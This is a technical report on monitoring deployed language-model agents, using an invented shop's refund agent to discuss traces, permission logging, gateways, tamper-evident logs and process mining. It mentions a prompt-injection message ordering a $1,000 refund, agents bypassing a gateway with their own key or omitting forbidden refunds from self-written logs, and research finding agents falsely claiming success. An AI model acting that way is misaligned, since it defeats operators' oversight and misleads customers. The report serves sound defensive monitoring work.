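# Monitoring Deployed AI Agents with Process-Linked Logs, Anomaly Detection and Run Limits

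## What an operator can see of a running agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that produces text in response to text, selects the next action and ordinary software carries it out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes agents from other programs by whether the model controls the workflow. Simple chatbots and message classifiers are not agents because, although they use a language model, its output does not determine what the software does next. Companies now use agents to move money and change records. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent in production (live use with real customers and data), is responsible for the results. Monitoring is the operator's continuing work of recording what the agent does, assessing the record, and intervening when necessary.

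### The agent loop

The example throughout is an invented online shop whose agent handles refund claims. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and notifies the customer.

The language model only receives and returns text, so a program around it does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the refund agent works the same way. The program first assembles a prompt, which is the text sent to the model. It contains the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools, and the customer's message. The model returns either a final text or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to outside software, such as a request to the order database to find order 48213. The program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt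 back to the model. It repeats this until the model returns text without a tool call.

A step is one pass through the loop, consisting of one model call and any tool calls that result from it. A run is one execution of the agent, from the request that starts it until it stops. The refund agent's simplest run has five steps. The first four each contain one tool call (order, policy, refund, e-mail), and the fifth contains only closing text.

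The model only outputs requests for actions, and ordinary code carries them out. With a refund, for example, the operator can inspect the call, hold it or refuse it before the code makes the payment. The operator can control single actions only at this point.

The loop also affects what the agent costs. Models process text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and providers bill by the token. Codex resends the whole history with every model call, as Bolin explains, so the total number of tokens sent grows much faster than the conversation does. If the first prompt has *a* tokens and every step adds *b* more, then *n* model calls send *n·a* + *b·n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. With *a* = 2,000 and *b* = 500, the refund agent's five calls send 15,000 tokens. A run of twenty calls sends 135,000, nine times as many tokens for four times as many calls. Caching, in which the provider reuses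 its computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, removes much of the extra computation when it succeeds.

The boundaries of a run are not always obvious. If a refund needs a manager's approval and the manager gives it the next morning, OpenAI's *Running agents* treats this as one run that paused and then resumed from its saved state. If the customer writes back about the same claim a day after the agent has finished, a new run begins. The end of a run doesn't prove that the work is complete. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes two signals. The software always emits the first when the loop ends. The second, which marks a completed task, appears only if the model produces it.

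### Where a refund can go wrong

The five parts of the job touch five systems.

| What the agent does | System it touches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the customer's message | Help desk, which holds the message and the writer's account number | The message contains a false claim, lacks an order number, or includes instructions aimed at the model |
| Looks up the order | Order database | The query matches another customer's order |
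| Checks the refund policy | Policy documents | The search returns last year's policy, or the model misreads an exception |
| Issues the refund | Payment service, which writes to the payment ledger | The amount or the recipient is wrong, or the agent repeats the call after a slow reply and pays twice |
| Notifies the customer | E-mail service | The e-mail promises a refund that the payment service never made |

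The first three rows only read data, while the last two change something outside the agent. A mistake in an early step does no harm until a later step acts on it, which can be several steps later. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, count acting on the outside world among the main differences between agents and earlier software. Designers of older platforms assumed that programs would act on resources the platform controlled, whereas an agent sends e-mails and payments that nobody can simply roll back.

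The order look-up is the least obvious danger in the table. An odd result can mean that no better record exists, or that the server misinterpreted the query and discarded part of it. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, point out that an agent cannot tell these cases apart because both responses arrive with status 200, the standard web code for a successful request. In one of their examples, the server ignores a range of company sizes because it is written with a hyphen instead of the comma the vendor expects. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a response that looks successful but does not answer the request (an API is the interface through which one program calls another).

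The trouble with the e-mail is that it is the agent's own account of its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it "false success" when an agent says a task is complete but the state of the system shows otherwise. The shop can tell from the payment ledger whether a refund took place, but not from the e-mail.

### Traces, spans and gateways

A run is usually recorded as a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, describes a trace in *Traces* as a set of spans. Each span records one timed operation, with its name, start and end, and usually the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Spans in the same trace share a trace identifier, and the root span, which has no parent, covers the whole trace. A normal refund might leave the trace below. Its labels come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic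 Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a naming standard still in development, in which `invoke_agent` marks the agent's execution, `chat` a model call and `execute_tool` a tool call.

```
invoke_agent  refund-agent               13.6 s
├── chat          → order look-up         2.1 s
├── execute_tool  find_order              0.3 s
├── chat          → policy search         1.9 s
├── execute_tool  search_policy           0.4 s
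├── chat          → refund                3.2 s
├── execute_tool  issue_refund            1.1 s
├── chat          → e-mail                2.4 s
├── execute_tool  send_email              0.5 s
└── chat          → closing text          1.6 s
```

A step here is a `chat` line together with the tool line under it, if there is one. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and GitHub call this a turn. OpenAI's *Tracing* uses "turn" for the whole path from the user's message to the reply, which is a run in this report's terms, and "step" for any single span. An operator comparing numbers from two vendors' agents should first check which unit each vendor counts.

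Separate spans let the operator find the slow operation in a run or the point where two runs diverge. *A²E* (2026), which presents an auditing engine for agents, notes that the final response alone would not allow this. But the trace may arrive late. OpenAI builds traces only after a turn ends, and token counts can arrive later still (a blank count means unknown, not zero). Until then, the operator can follow the run through live events.

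The natural place to intervene during a run is a gateway, a service outside the agent through which its model calls and tool calls must pass. Some gateways handle model traffic. The one in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) sits between a large company and several vendors' models and meters their use. Others sit in front of tools, and Steinder and Franke want these to block irreversible calls that lack special authorisation. In the shop, a tool gateway would receive the refund call before the payment service does. If the agent's program also holds its own key to the payment service, it can bypass the gateway and make payments that the gateway doesn't record.

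### A wrong refund without a single error

Maria Novak writes from her customer account that her new lamp arrived broken, but she gives no order number. The model requests a look-up by surname, product and account number but misspells the name of the account field. The order database drops the unrecognised filter and returns the latest lamp order under the name Novak, which belongs to Marek Novak, a stranger to Maria. The order is nine days old, within the thirty days the policy allows. The payment service sends €60 to the card on the order, which is Marek's, and the e-mail service sends Maria a message saying that her money is on its way.

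All four tool calls returned status 200. OpenTelemetry gives every span one of three statuses: Unset, Error or Ok. Unset is the default and means that the operation finished without an error. All ten spans in this run are Unset. The trace has the same shape as the one above and covers about the same length of time.

The operator can see the mistake only by comparing the account number in the help desk, which is Maria's, with the one next to the refunded order in the order database, which is Marek's. An operator who hasn't recorded both numbers under the same run and compared them will probably first learn of the mistake when Maria writes again.

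### Server monitoring, testing and guardrails

Ordinary server monitoring would have shown nothing wrong. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, notes that common monitoring tools count a request as successful if it returns HTTP status 200 within an acceptable time, whatever the content. Steinder and Franke make the same objection to health probes, the automatic checks that restart a program when it stops responding, because a probe cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The shop still needs server monitoring, since no agent can refund anybody while the payment service is down, but that monitoring doesn't check the refund itself.

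Before release, a test with two customers called Novak would have shown the payment going to the wrong one, because testers choose the cases and know the right outcome of each. In production nobody supplies the right answer, which is much of why monitoring is difficult. Steinder and Franke argue that nobody can validate an agent's paths beforehand, because the agent composes them as it goes and the same input can lead to a different path on the next run. An agent that passes a test may therefore still fail the same case later.

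A guardrail is an automatic check on a single item, such as an incoming message, an outgoing reply or one tool call. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000, which an input guardrail should block. Maria's message is polite, true and on topic, so it contains nothing that a message filter should block.

A guardrail on the refund tool might do better, if somebody had written one that compares the two account numbers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises operators to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final reply. A check that runs in parallel with the agent saves time but can finish after the payment has gone out, so a check on payments should finish before the money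 is sent. A good check would have prevented this refund, but somebody has to think of it first. Operators discover which checks are missing through monitoring, so the boundary between guardrails and monitoring is a little blurred.

### Four questions about a run

For every run, the operator must be able to tell what happened, whether it was normal, what it consumed, and whether it should continue. The Novak refund suggests that one good dashboard won't show all four.

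To find out what happened in a single run, the operator uses the trace together with the shop's own databases. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) caution in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, ten spans with exact timings do not help the operator find Marek if they contain no account numbers.

To judge whether a run was normal, an operator has to compare it with other runs. The trace of a single run doesn't show whether three order look-ups in a row are unusual, so the operator needs a record of how often past runs made three. Even with that record, a run that looks normal may be incorrect. The Novak run took the usual route in the usual time, so a comparison of routes would not flag it. A customer who returns goods from four orders at once, on the other hand, causes a run that looks very unusual, though every refund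 may be correct.

Consumption means tokens, time and the money the operator pays for them. The wrong refund consumed no more than a right one would have. An agent that searches the policy documents forty times harms no customer, and no single search looks like a fault, but each one lengthens the prompt for the next model call and raises the bill. The operator notices this only by adding up consumption over the whole run, and has to decide what limit to set on the total.

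Whether the run should continue depends on its next action. Suppose an expensive and unusual run has just paid a customer and is about to send the e-mail explaining the payment. Stopping it now saves almost nothing and leaves the customer with unexplained money. Stopping it just before the payment would have done little harm and would probably have been wise, even though the run was just as unusual then and had cost almost as much. To decide, the operator has to know what the next action is, whether anyone can undo it, and who has the authority to approve it. The operator needs this answer before the program executes the call, whereas answers to the other three questions are still useful the next morning.

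## What to record about each action, and where to record it

The operator could not see that the shop had paid the wrong Novak, because the trace contained no account numbers. Recording such details is hard because much of what explains an action is private customer data, and some of it exists only briefly. After the call ends, an operator can seldom work out which text the model received or whose permission the payment service checked.

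### A full record of one refund

Below is a full record of the call that paid Marek Novak, with invented values.

```
RUN            run-7f21, step 3
INPUT
  message      help desk 88120, from account C-1042 (Maria Novak)
  retrieved    order 51877, account C-2217 (Marek Novak), 2026-11-22
               returns policy: 30 days
  arguments    order 51877, 60.00 EUR, request key 7f21-03
ACTION         issue_refund, at the payment service
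CALLER
  requester    account C-1042, role "customer"
  agent        refund-agent
  delegated by none
  permission   credential "refund-bot": refunds up to 200 EUR
RESULT
  from tool    status 200, refund R-9034, "accepted"
  from agent   e-mail 33071 to C-1042: "Your money is on its way"
TIME           2026-12-01, 10:14:09.9 to 10:14:11.0 UTC
TOKENS         3,000 input (2,500 of them cached), 120 output
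COST           0.0027 EUR
VERSIONS       model 2026-10, prompt 41, order tool 3.2,
               refund tool 1.8, returns policy 2026-10-01
```

Both account numbers now stand in one record, so a short program can compare them and find the mistake.

The program that runs the agent has to collect these lines from several places. The message comes from the help desk, the arguments from the model's tool call, the word "accepted" from the payment service and the token counts from the model provider. The agent's claim comes last, because the agent writes the e-mail one step after the payment, so the program has to add the claim to the record afterwards or link the two.

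The tokens belong to the model call that requested the payment, since the payment itself uses none. Under OpenTelemetry's naming rules, the input count includes cached tokens, so anyone calculating the cost has to separate them first. Suppose the provider charges €2 per million new input tokens, €0.20 per million cached ones and €10 per million output tokens. The 500 new tokens cost €0.0010, the 2,500 cached ones €0.0005 and the 120 output tokens €0.0012, for a total of €0.0027. Charging all 3,000 input tokens at the full price and then adding the cached ones again gives €0.0077, nearly three times as much.

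| Missing field | Question the operator can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | What did Maria ask for? |
| Retrieved text | Did the model misread the right order, or did it receive the wrong one? |
| Tool arguments | Which order did the agent refund, and for how much? |
| Action | Did the agent send money or issue a voucher? |
| Requester | Did the money go to the person who asked for it? |
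| Agent and delegating agent | Which program made the call, and did another agent tell it to? |
| Permission used | Why did the payment service accept the call? |
| Tool's result | Did the payment service accept the refund, and under which number? |
| Agent's claim | What does Maria believe has happened? |
| Time | Was the order still within thirty days? If a manager approved the refund, did the approval come first? |
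| Tokens and cost | What did the shop pay the model provider for this decision? |
| Versions | Which other runs could contain the same fault? |

The log should include the retrieved text, even though the order database will remain available. Staff correct orders and replace policies, and after they do, nobody can tell what text the model was given.

Recording the tool and model versions helps the operator work out why an action failed. In the Novak run, the model misspelled the name of the account field. Without the version of the order tool, the operator cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or used a name that was correct last week, before somebody renamed the field. A misspelling may affect only one run, whereas a renamed field affects every run since the change. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the name of the model the program requested and the name of the model that answered,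 because the two can differ.

### Who asked, who acted and whose permission the agent used

Many logs have a single "user" field, but for an agent the operator needs four fields: the human who made the request, the agent's own identity, the agent that delegated the task (if any), and the permission the tool checked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

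One field is too few when an agent acts on one person's request with another person's credentials. For example, Dana, a support clerk, is allowed to refund up to €100. A customer wants €400 back for an armchair, and Dana tells the agent to pay it. The engineer who installed the agent gave it the credentials of Tom, an administrator whose refunds have no limit. The payment service checks Tom's credentials, finds them valid and pays.

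If the "user" field contains the owner of the credentials, Tom seems to have paid a customer he has never heard of. If it contains the requester, Dana seems to have paid €400, and nobody can explain how she exceeded her limit. If it contains the agent's name, no person appears in the entry. Each of these entries is true, but with four fields the operator can see that Dana requested the payment, that her limit was €100, and that the agent used Tom's authority to make the payment.

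Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that has more authority than the person it works for and uses the extra authority on that person's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in record-keeping, the "attribution gap", in which a call passes authentication but nobody can trace it back to a task a human authorised. A log that contains only Tom's name has this gap because it doesn't identify the task.

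The agent's €400 payment may be legitimate even though it exceeds Dana's €100 limit. The shop may have decided to let the agent pay more than a clerk, perhaps because it applies the policy more evenly. In that case, the agent should have its own credentials and limit, and the record has to identify the rule or person that gave it permission. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) provides for this with a chain of named parties: the requester, the owner of the policy, the owner of the running system, the final authority and any approvers. Its records also include whether the account the agent used belonged to the company or to an individual, on the ground that the actor's identity alone isn't enough for a reviewer.

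The log must record roles as they were at the time of the call. If Dana becomes a team leader next week with a limit of €500, anyone who looks up her role later will think the payment was within her limit. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore requires a self-contained authorisation trace, which a reviewer can judge without querying current permissions or replaying the work.

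Delegation between agents makes all this harder. Suppose a triage agent reads support mail and passes refund claims to the refund agent. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) examines such chains with a prototype that handles health-insurance claims. In the prototype's simpler configuration, the calling agent signs a description of the situation with its private key. The receiving agent verifies the signature and checks that the sender is the caller it expected. These checks establish which agent made the latest hand-over, but not whether the person at the start of the chain authorised the work.

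A fuller configuration adds evidence that is passed along with the task: an identifier for the origin, the ordered path of delegation, the time of issue, and hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) of the origin's context and of the authorisation details. A checksum that uses a secret key shared among the agents protects this evidence. An outsider cannot alter the evidence unnoticed, but an agent that holds the key can, by computing a new valid checksum. In the shop, the triage agent could replace Dana with her manager and the refund agent would accept the change. A signature that only the originating system can produce would prevent this substitution.

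Part of this information already has a standard format. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) bases its delegation on RFC 8693, a standard for exchanging one access token for another. (An access token is a credential that a program sends with its requests, unrelated to a language model's tokens.) The new token can identify both the person and the agent acting for that person, so the payment service can log the two separately.

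*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for calls between agents. It has fields for the calling agent, the agent it called and the scope of the permission, but none for a human. To find Dana, a reader has to follow the parent identifiers up to the top of the trace, which fails if any record on the way is lost. It's safer to name the requester in every record. The guide also advises operators to log the authorisation token. Anyone who can read the log could use an access token that is still valid, so an operator should log the token's identifier and scope instead.

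### The tool's result and the agent's claim

The record of the Novak refund has two lines for the result because one comes from the payment service and the other from the model. The program should log the service's response before the model receives it. If the program takes the result from the agent's closing text instead, it will log any misreading by the model as fact, and the operator cannot detect a false report of success.

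The result of an action is hard to record when the reply is slow. Suppose the payment service takes 40 seconds to answer a refund request, but the program stops waiting after 30. The program should record the result as "unknown" because the tool has returned nothing, even if the agent writes that the refund failed and that it will try again. If the log allows only "succeeded" and "failed", the program has to enter something false, and a clerk who reads "failed" may pay the refund a second time. The request key in the record reduces this danger. This label stays the same when the agent repeats a call, so a payment service that supports such keys will recognise the repetition and return the number of the first refund.

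"Accepted" also means only that the payment service has agreed to send the money, not that the payee has been paid, since the bank can still return the money the next day. The log should record the service's own word rather than change it to "success".

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for much of this record. The agent span, `invoke_agent`, has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model and the token counts. A later version of the agent page adds a workflow span, `invoke_workflow`, for a process that coordinates several agents or other operations. Monitoring software should create a workflow span only if it can reliably tell a workflow from a single agent. The workflow span has a name and can include an error type and messages, but it has no token counts of its own.

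OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a tool span, `execute_tool`, with fields for the tool's name, its type and an identifier for the call. The software records the call's arguments and result only if the operator opts in. An operator who installs standard monitoring with its default settings will therefore get a record of a Novak refund without the order number, amount or account. The tool span also has no fields for tokens, so the record above draws on at least two spans, one for the tool call and one for the model call that requested it. The operator has to add fields for the prompt and tool versions.

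OpenTelemetry's own pages mark the agent, workflow and tool spans in these conventions as "Development", along with every field specific to generative AI. Only a few general fields, such as the error type and the server address, are stable. Secondary sites disagree about whether the conventions are stable. According to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, the project has since moved the conventions to their own repository and no longer maintains the old pages. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August.

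To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry tells developers of older monitoring software to keep the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. Two programs in the same organization can therefore use different names for the same fact, so the operator should record which version of the conventions each one follows.

The conventions offer little for recording a caller's role. OpenTelemetry's *Enduser* lists an identifier for the end user and a pseudonymous alternative. It deprecates an older field for the user's role in favor of `user.roles`, which OpenTelemetry's *User* defines as the list of roles at the time of the event. OpenTelemetry also once had a field for the scope of the user's permissions, with the example value "read:message, write:files", but removed it and offers no replacement "at this time". The shop can therefore record Dana as a clerk in a standard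 field, but it has to invent a field for the unlimited permission that came with Tom's credentials.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that such gaps exist because the conventions were meant for developers looking for bugs. It notes that the conventions have no field for whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it. One OpenTelemetry contributor has proposed a field that would distinguish agents started directly from those started by another agent. Scheduled jobs and ordinary program logic would count as direct starts, so the field would not show whether a human was involved.

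### What research systems record

The gap extends beyond one standard. Wang and colleagues selected 90 core studies on agent logs, published between 2024 and August 2026. Most deal with organising or analysing logs. Sixteen propose ways of producing them, which the survey compares on ten criteria.

Three of the criteria cover where a system observes the agent: across a whole run, at single calls to models and tools, or in the communication between agents and components. Five cover what the system records: context, inputs and results, runtime figures such as time and tokens, reasoning, and permissions. The remaining two cover whether the system works from inside the agent's software or intercepts traffic at an outer boundary.

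Wang and colleagues found that these systems commonly record inputs, outputs, runtime figures and context, while fewer record reasoning or permissions. For example, they name two systems that record reasoning and three that record permissions. Under their fairly strict tests, a log that identifies the agent counts as recording permissions only if it also shows what determined whether the action was allowed, and prompts and replies don't count as reasoning. The log for Dana's payment, which identified only the refund agent, would fail both tests.

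They attribute the difference to effort. A program can observe inputs, outputs and timings by watching a call, but somebody has to expose reasoning and permissions deliberately and attach them to the right action. Later analysis cannot fully recover what was left out. The survey describes a tool, Watson, that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference. Permissions are even harder to recover, since nothing in the text of Dana's request points to Tom's credentials.

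Wang and colleagues compared sixteen research systems and excluded industrial documentation that lacked technical detail, so their comparison doesn't measure what companies log in practice. But the OpenTelemetry conventions, which people in industry use, are also weak on permissions.

Permissions matter more to the shop than reasoning, the other missing kind of information. Recorded reasoning can help an engineer find the step where a run went wrong, but the model wrote it, so it may contain the same mistake. In the Novak run, the agent would probably have written that it had found the customer's order.

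### Recording inside the agent, in the operating system or at a gateway

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent's actions from inside the agent by replacing each of its public methods with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a start event, calls the original method, and then writes either a completion event, with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event.

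The package sorts its records into three groups, which AlSayyad and colleagues call surfaces. The operational surface contains method calls. The cognitive surface contains prompts, replies and any reasoning the model has marked as such. The contextual surface contains requests to databases, web services and files. All the records carry trace identifiers, so for the order look-up, an engineer can read the model's stated plan next to the database query that followed it.

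The design has drawbacks for a refund agent. The wrapper stores summaries of arguments and results, so the operator has to check that the summaries keep the account numbers. Logging failures never block the agent, which keeps the service running but lets a payment go through unrecorded. Some operators would rather refuse a payment call when it can't be logged. AlSayyad and colleagues call the extra load on the agent minimal but report no measurements. The wrapper also covers only the code it wraps, so if the agent runs a command that starts another program, the log will contain the command but not necessarily what the other program did.

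*AgentSight* (2025) records from the operating system and needs no changes to the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets small programs observe events inside the kernel. AgentSight captures the agent's exchanges with the model and links them to the network and kernel events it records, so an engineer can connect a model's reply with its effects on the machine. Those effects can include the program that the wrapper missed.

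AlSayyad and colleagues object that such tracing takes little account of the agent's intent and reasoning. In the shop, an engineer might see that the agent sent a request to the payment service, but would still have to work out which claim it belonged to and who had asked for it. The method also works only on machines where the operator can install it. If a model provider runs a tool on its own servers, the operator has no probes there and can't trace what the tool does.

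A gateway in front of the tools is the best place to record permissions, because every call arrives there with its credentials, arguments and destination. It can also record the tool's response before the agent receives it. Unless the model's traffic also passes through the gateway, it has no record of the customer's message, the retrieved policy or the model's reasoning. It also misses any payment the agent makes with its own key.

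According to Wang and colleagues, most systems record from the inside, fewer record at a boundary, and only a few do both. The refund agent needs both. Its program can send the trace identifier with each call, and the gateway can include that identifier in its own record so that the two records can be matched. The gateway should take the requester's name from a signed access token, because a name copied from the agent's request would be unverified.

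### Logs that an agent writes about itself

Possible omissions are another reason to keep a record outside the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that never invents an action in its log but may leave one out. Suppose the log shows one refund. The agent may have made only that one, or it may have made a second, forbidden refund and omitted it. The log is identical in both cases, so no sound rule based only on the log can distinguish them, however detailed its entries are.

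The remedy is for the operator to compare the log, in both directions, with a record that the agent does not write. The shop would check that every refund in the log has a ledger entry, which exposes invented refunds, and that every refund in the ledger has a log entry, which exposes omitted ones.

A match shows that a refund happened, but not that anyone authorised it. An agent often records its own approvals, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, so an entry reading "approved by manager" may be only the agent's own claim. If the shop's policy requires a manager's approval, the approval should come from a system that the agent cannot write to. It should also cover the arguments that determine the effect, which for a refund are the amount and the recipient, so that approval of €60 for Maria cannot be used to refund €60 to Marek.

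The operator also has to protect entries after the program has written them. AgentTrace keeps append-only files, in which the software adds new lines without changing old ones, but an administrator of the machine could still replace a whole file. A common defence is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute all the later ones to hide the change. The operator regularly stores the latest hash somewhere else to guard against someone doing this or cutting off the end of the log. These measures don't help if an action was never logged.

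### Privacy and security

Full logging creates a privacy and security risk. A complete log of the refund agent's actions contains customers' names, addresses and purchases, along with whatever they mention in their complaints, such as an illness. It may also contain passwords or access tokens that passed through tool calls. A thief might find the log more convenient than the original systems because it holds their contents in one place.

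OpenTelemetry's conventions state that monitoring software should not capture instructions, messages and model outputs by default, citing storage costs, legal requirements and the need for different access rules for operational and user data. Operators who want the content can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing environments or where the storage complies with privacy rules. For production with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and placing only a reference on the span. An engineer investigating slow refunds can then work with the timings without having access to Maria's message, which only the few people who handle complaints can open.

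Redaction (removing sensitive parts before storage) has to be selective. Nobody needs full card numbers or passwords to investigate a refund, but if the software removes both account numbers, the log again doesn't show the Novak mistake. A keyed hash avoids this by replacing each account number with a code computed with a secret key, so that the same number always produces the same code. An investigator can then see that the requester and the owner of the order are different people without learning who they are. The key is necessary because account numbers are short, and without it anyone could compute the codes of all possible numbers and look up the match. OpenTelemetry warns that even a pseudonymous identifier is sensitive, since someone may be able to link it to a person.

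According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), one advantage of following the conventions is that spans automatically pass through an operator's existing sampling and redaction rules. This saves work, but rules written for web servers may miss names in the middle of a complaint and may discard far too much.

Sampling means keeping only some of the traces. Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds, ten of them wrong, and keeps a random tenth of the traces. It can expect to keep the trace of one wrong refund, and when Maria complains, the chance of finding hers is one in ten. If the shop decides which traces to keep at the start of each run, it cannot pick out the important runs, because nobody knows yet whether the agent will pay anything. The shop could decide after the run has ended, or it could keep every call that changes something outside the agent and sample only the calls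 that read. Where an operator has set up separate storage for content, OpenTelemetry also recommends uploading the content even for spans that the sampling rule discards.

An append-only log is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete personal data. Separate storage helps here as well, because the permanent entry can hold only the amount, the permission, the result, the coded account numbers and a reference to the content. The shop can then delete the content when it no longer needs it. Alternatively, it can encrypt each customer's content with a separate key and later destroy the key. How long to keep the content depends on how late problems come to light. For example, a thirty-day log is too short if customers have ninety days to complain about a refund.

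### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12 of the text adopted in 2024, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article 12 sets specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it doesn't mention caller roles or permissions.

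Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. "Operator" here means a deployer, although the Act uses the word for a wider group. A company that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider.

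None of the three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles. For stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems embedded in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

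An agent that refunds lamps is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these articles will probably never require the shop to log its refunds. If the same shop used an agent to screen job applicants, the articles would apply to that agent from December 2027. Data protection law already applies to both agents' logs.

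## Linking technical events to a business process

The shop's head of customer service wants to know how many refund claims are still open, how often the agent pays without checking the policy, and whether customers received the money it promised them. She can't get these answers directly from a log of spans, because each span belongs to a run and her questions are about claims. The operator can connect runs to claims with process mining, a set of techniques for finding out how an organisation's processes work in practice from the records its software keeps.

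### Cases, activities and the event log

A case is one instance of a business process, such as one refund claim. An activity is a named step of that process, such as "check refund policy", and it keeps its name whether an agent or a clerk performs it. An event records one activity in one case at one time. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) represents an event as a tuple, *e* = (*c*, *a*, *t*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ), where *c* is the case identifier, *a* is the activity, *t* is the time, and *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ are any further details, such as an amount.

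A case's history consists of all events with its case identifier, in time order, and an event log is a collection of these histories. The same sequence of activities may occur hundreds of times in a log, and process mining relies heavily on counting these repetitions. Specialists call a case's history a "trace", but to avoid confusion with OpenTelemetry's term, this report uses "trace" only for the record of a run.

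A system of record is the business database whose entries the organisation treats as the truth. The shop uses the payment ledger for payments and the order database for who bought what. If the event log contains a refund and the ledger doesn't, the shop goes by the ledger.

### From spans to process events

The four tool calls in the Novak run become process events once the operator's software adds a case identifier, an activity and the business objects involved.

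The first step in linking technical events to a business process is to record a case identifier. When Maria's message arrives, the help desk opens claim RC-610, and the agent's program writes that number into every span. The program should take the number from the help desk, not from the model, because a model that picks the wrong order can also pick the wrong claim. If several agents share the work, each has to pass the number on. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request across agents has to join the logs. If the agents passed a shared trace identifier to one another, the logs could be joined directly on it, and the agents can pass the claim number along with it.

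Next, the software maps each tool call to an activity. The shop can do most of this with a short table in which `find_order` becomes "find order" and `issue_refund` becomes "pay refund". But some tools serve several activities. The agent uses `send_email` both to confirm a refund and to ask for a photo, for example, so the software has to check the e-mail template to tell "notify customer" from "request photo". Several calls may also form one activity, as when three policy searches in a row are a single policy check.

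Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, name each activity by joining the agent's name to the tool's name, which avoids a hand-made table. This is quick, but the activity's name changes whenever a developer renames the tool. It also misses activities without a tool call, such as judging whether a photo shows damage. For these, the operator could use the method in *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026), which groups model calls that share the same standing instructions and treats each group as one kind of action.

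Wang and colleagues point out that the same name can have different meanings in agent logs. If an older agent at the shop has its own `issue_refund` tool that pays in vouchers, the two tools need to be mapped to different activities.

The software then identifies the business objects each event concerns and looks them up in the systems of record. The result for claim RC-610 is shown below.

| Time | Activity | Business objects | Entry in the system of record |
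|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:04.1 | Find order | Order 51877 | Order database: belongs to account C-2217 |
| 10:14:06.3 | Check refund policy | Returns policy | Policy store: version of 2026-10-01 in force |
| 10:14:09.9 | Pay refund | Order 51877, refund R-9034 | Payment ledger: €60 to the card on order 51877 |
| 10:14:13.4 | Notify customer | E-mail 33071 | Help desk: claim and e-mail belong to account C-1042 |

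The software can attach the tokens and cost of each model call to the activity it led to, so model calls don't need their own rows. For example, the €0.0027 calculated earlier is recorded with "pay refund". The head of service can then see what a policy check costs across all claims.

### Checking the outcome

The shop can spot the mistake in the last column only if it compares the right entries. If the software only checks that refund R-9034 exists in the ledger and amounts to €60, it will find no error. An outcome check should therefore also test whether the customer was entitled to the refund, here by comparing the two account numbers.

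The shop also has to look for refunds missing from the ledger. Advani examined 9,876 recorded attempts by agents from eight model families at simulated customer-service tasks. Of these, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent claimed to have completed the task. Agents made this claim in almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of those in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the system's state. Advani does not treat this as proof that independent checking caused the difference, because only the telecom tasks allowed it.

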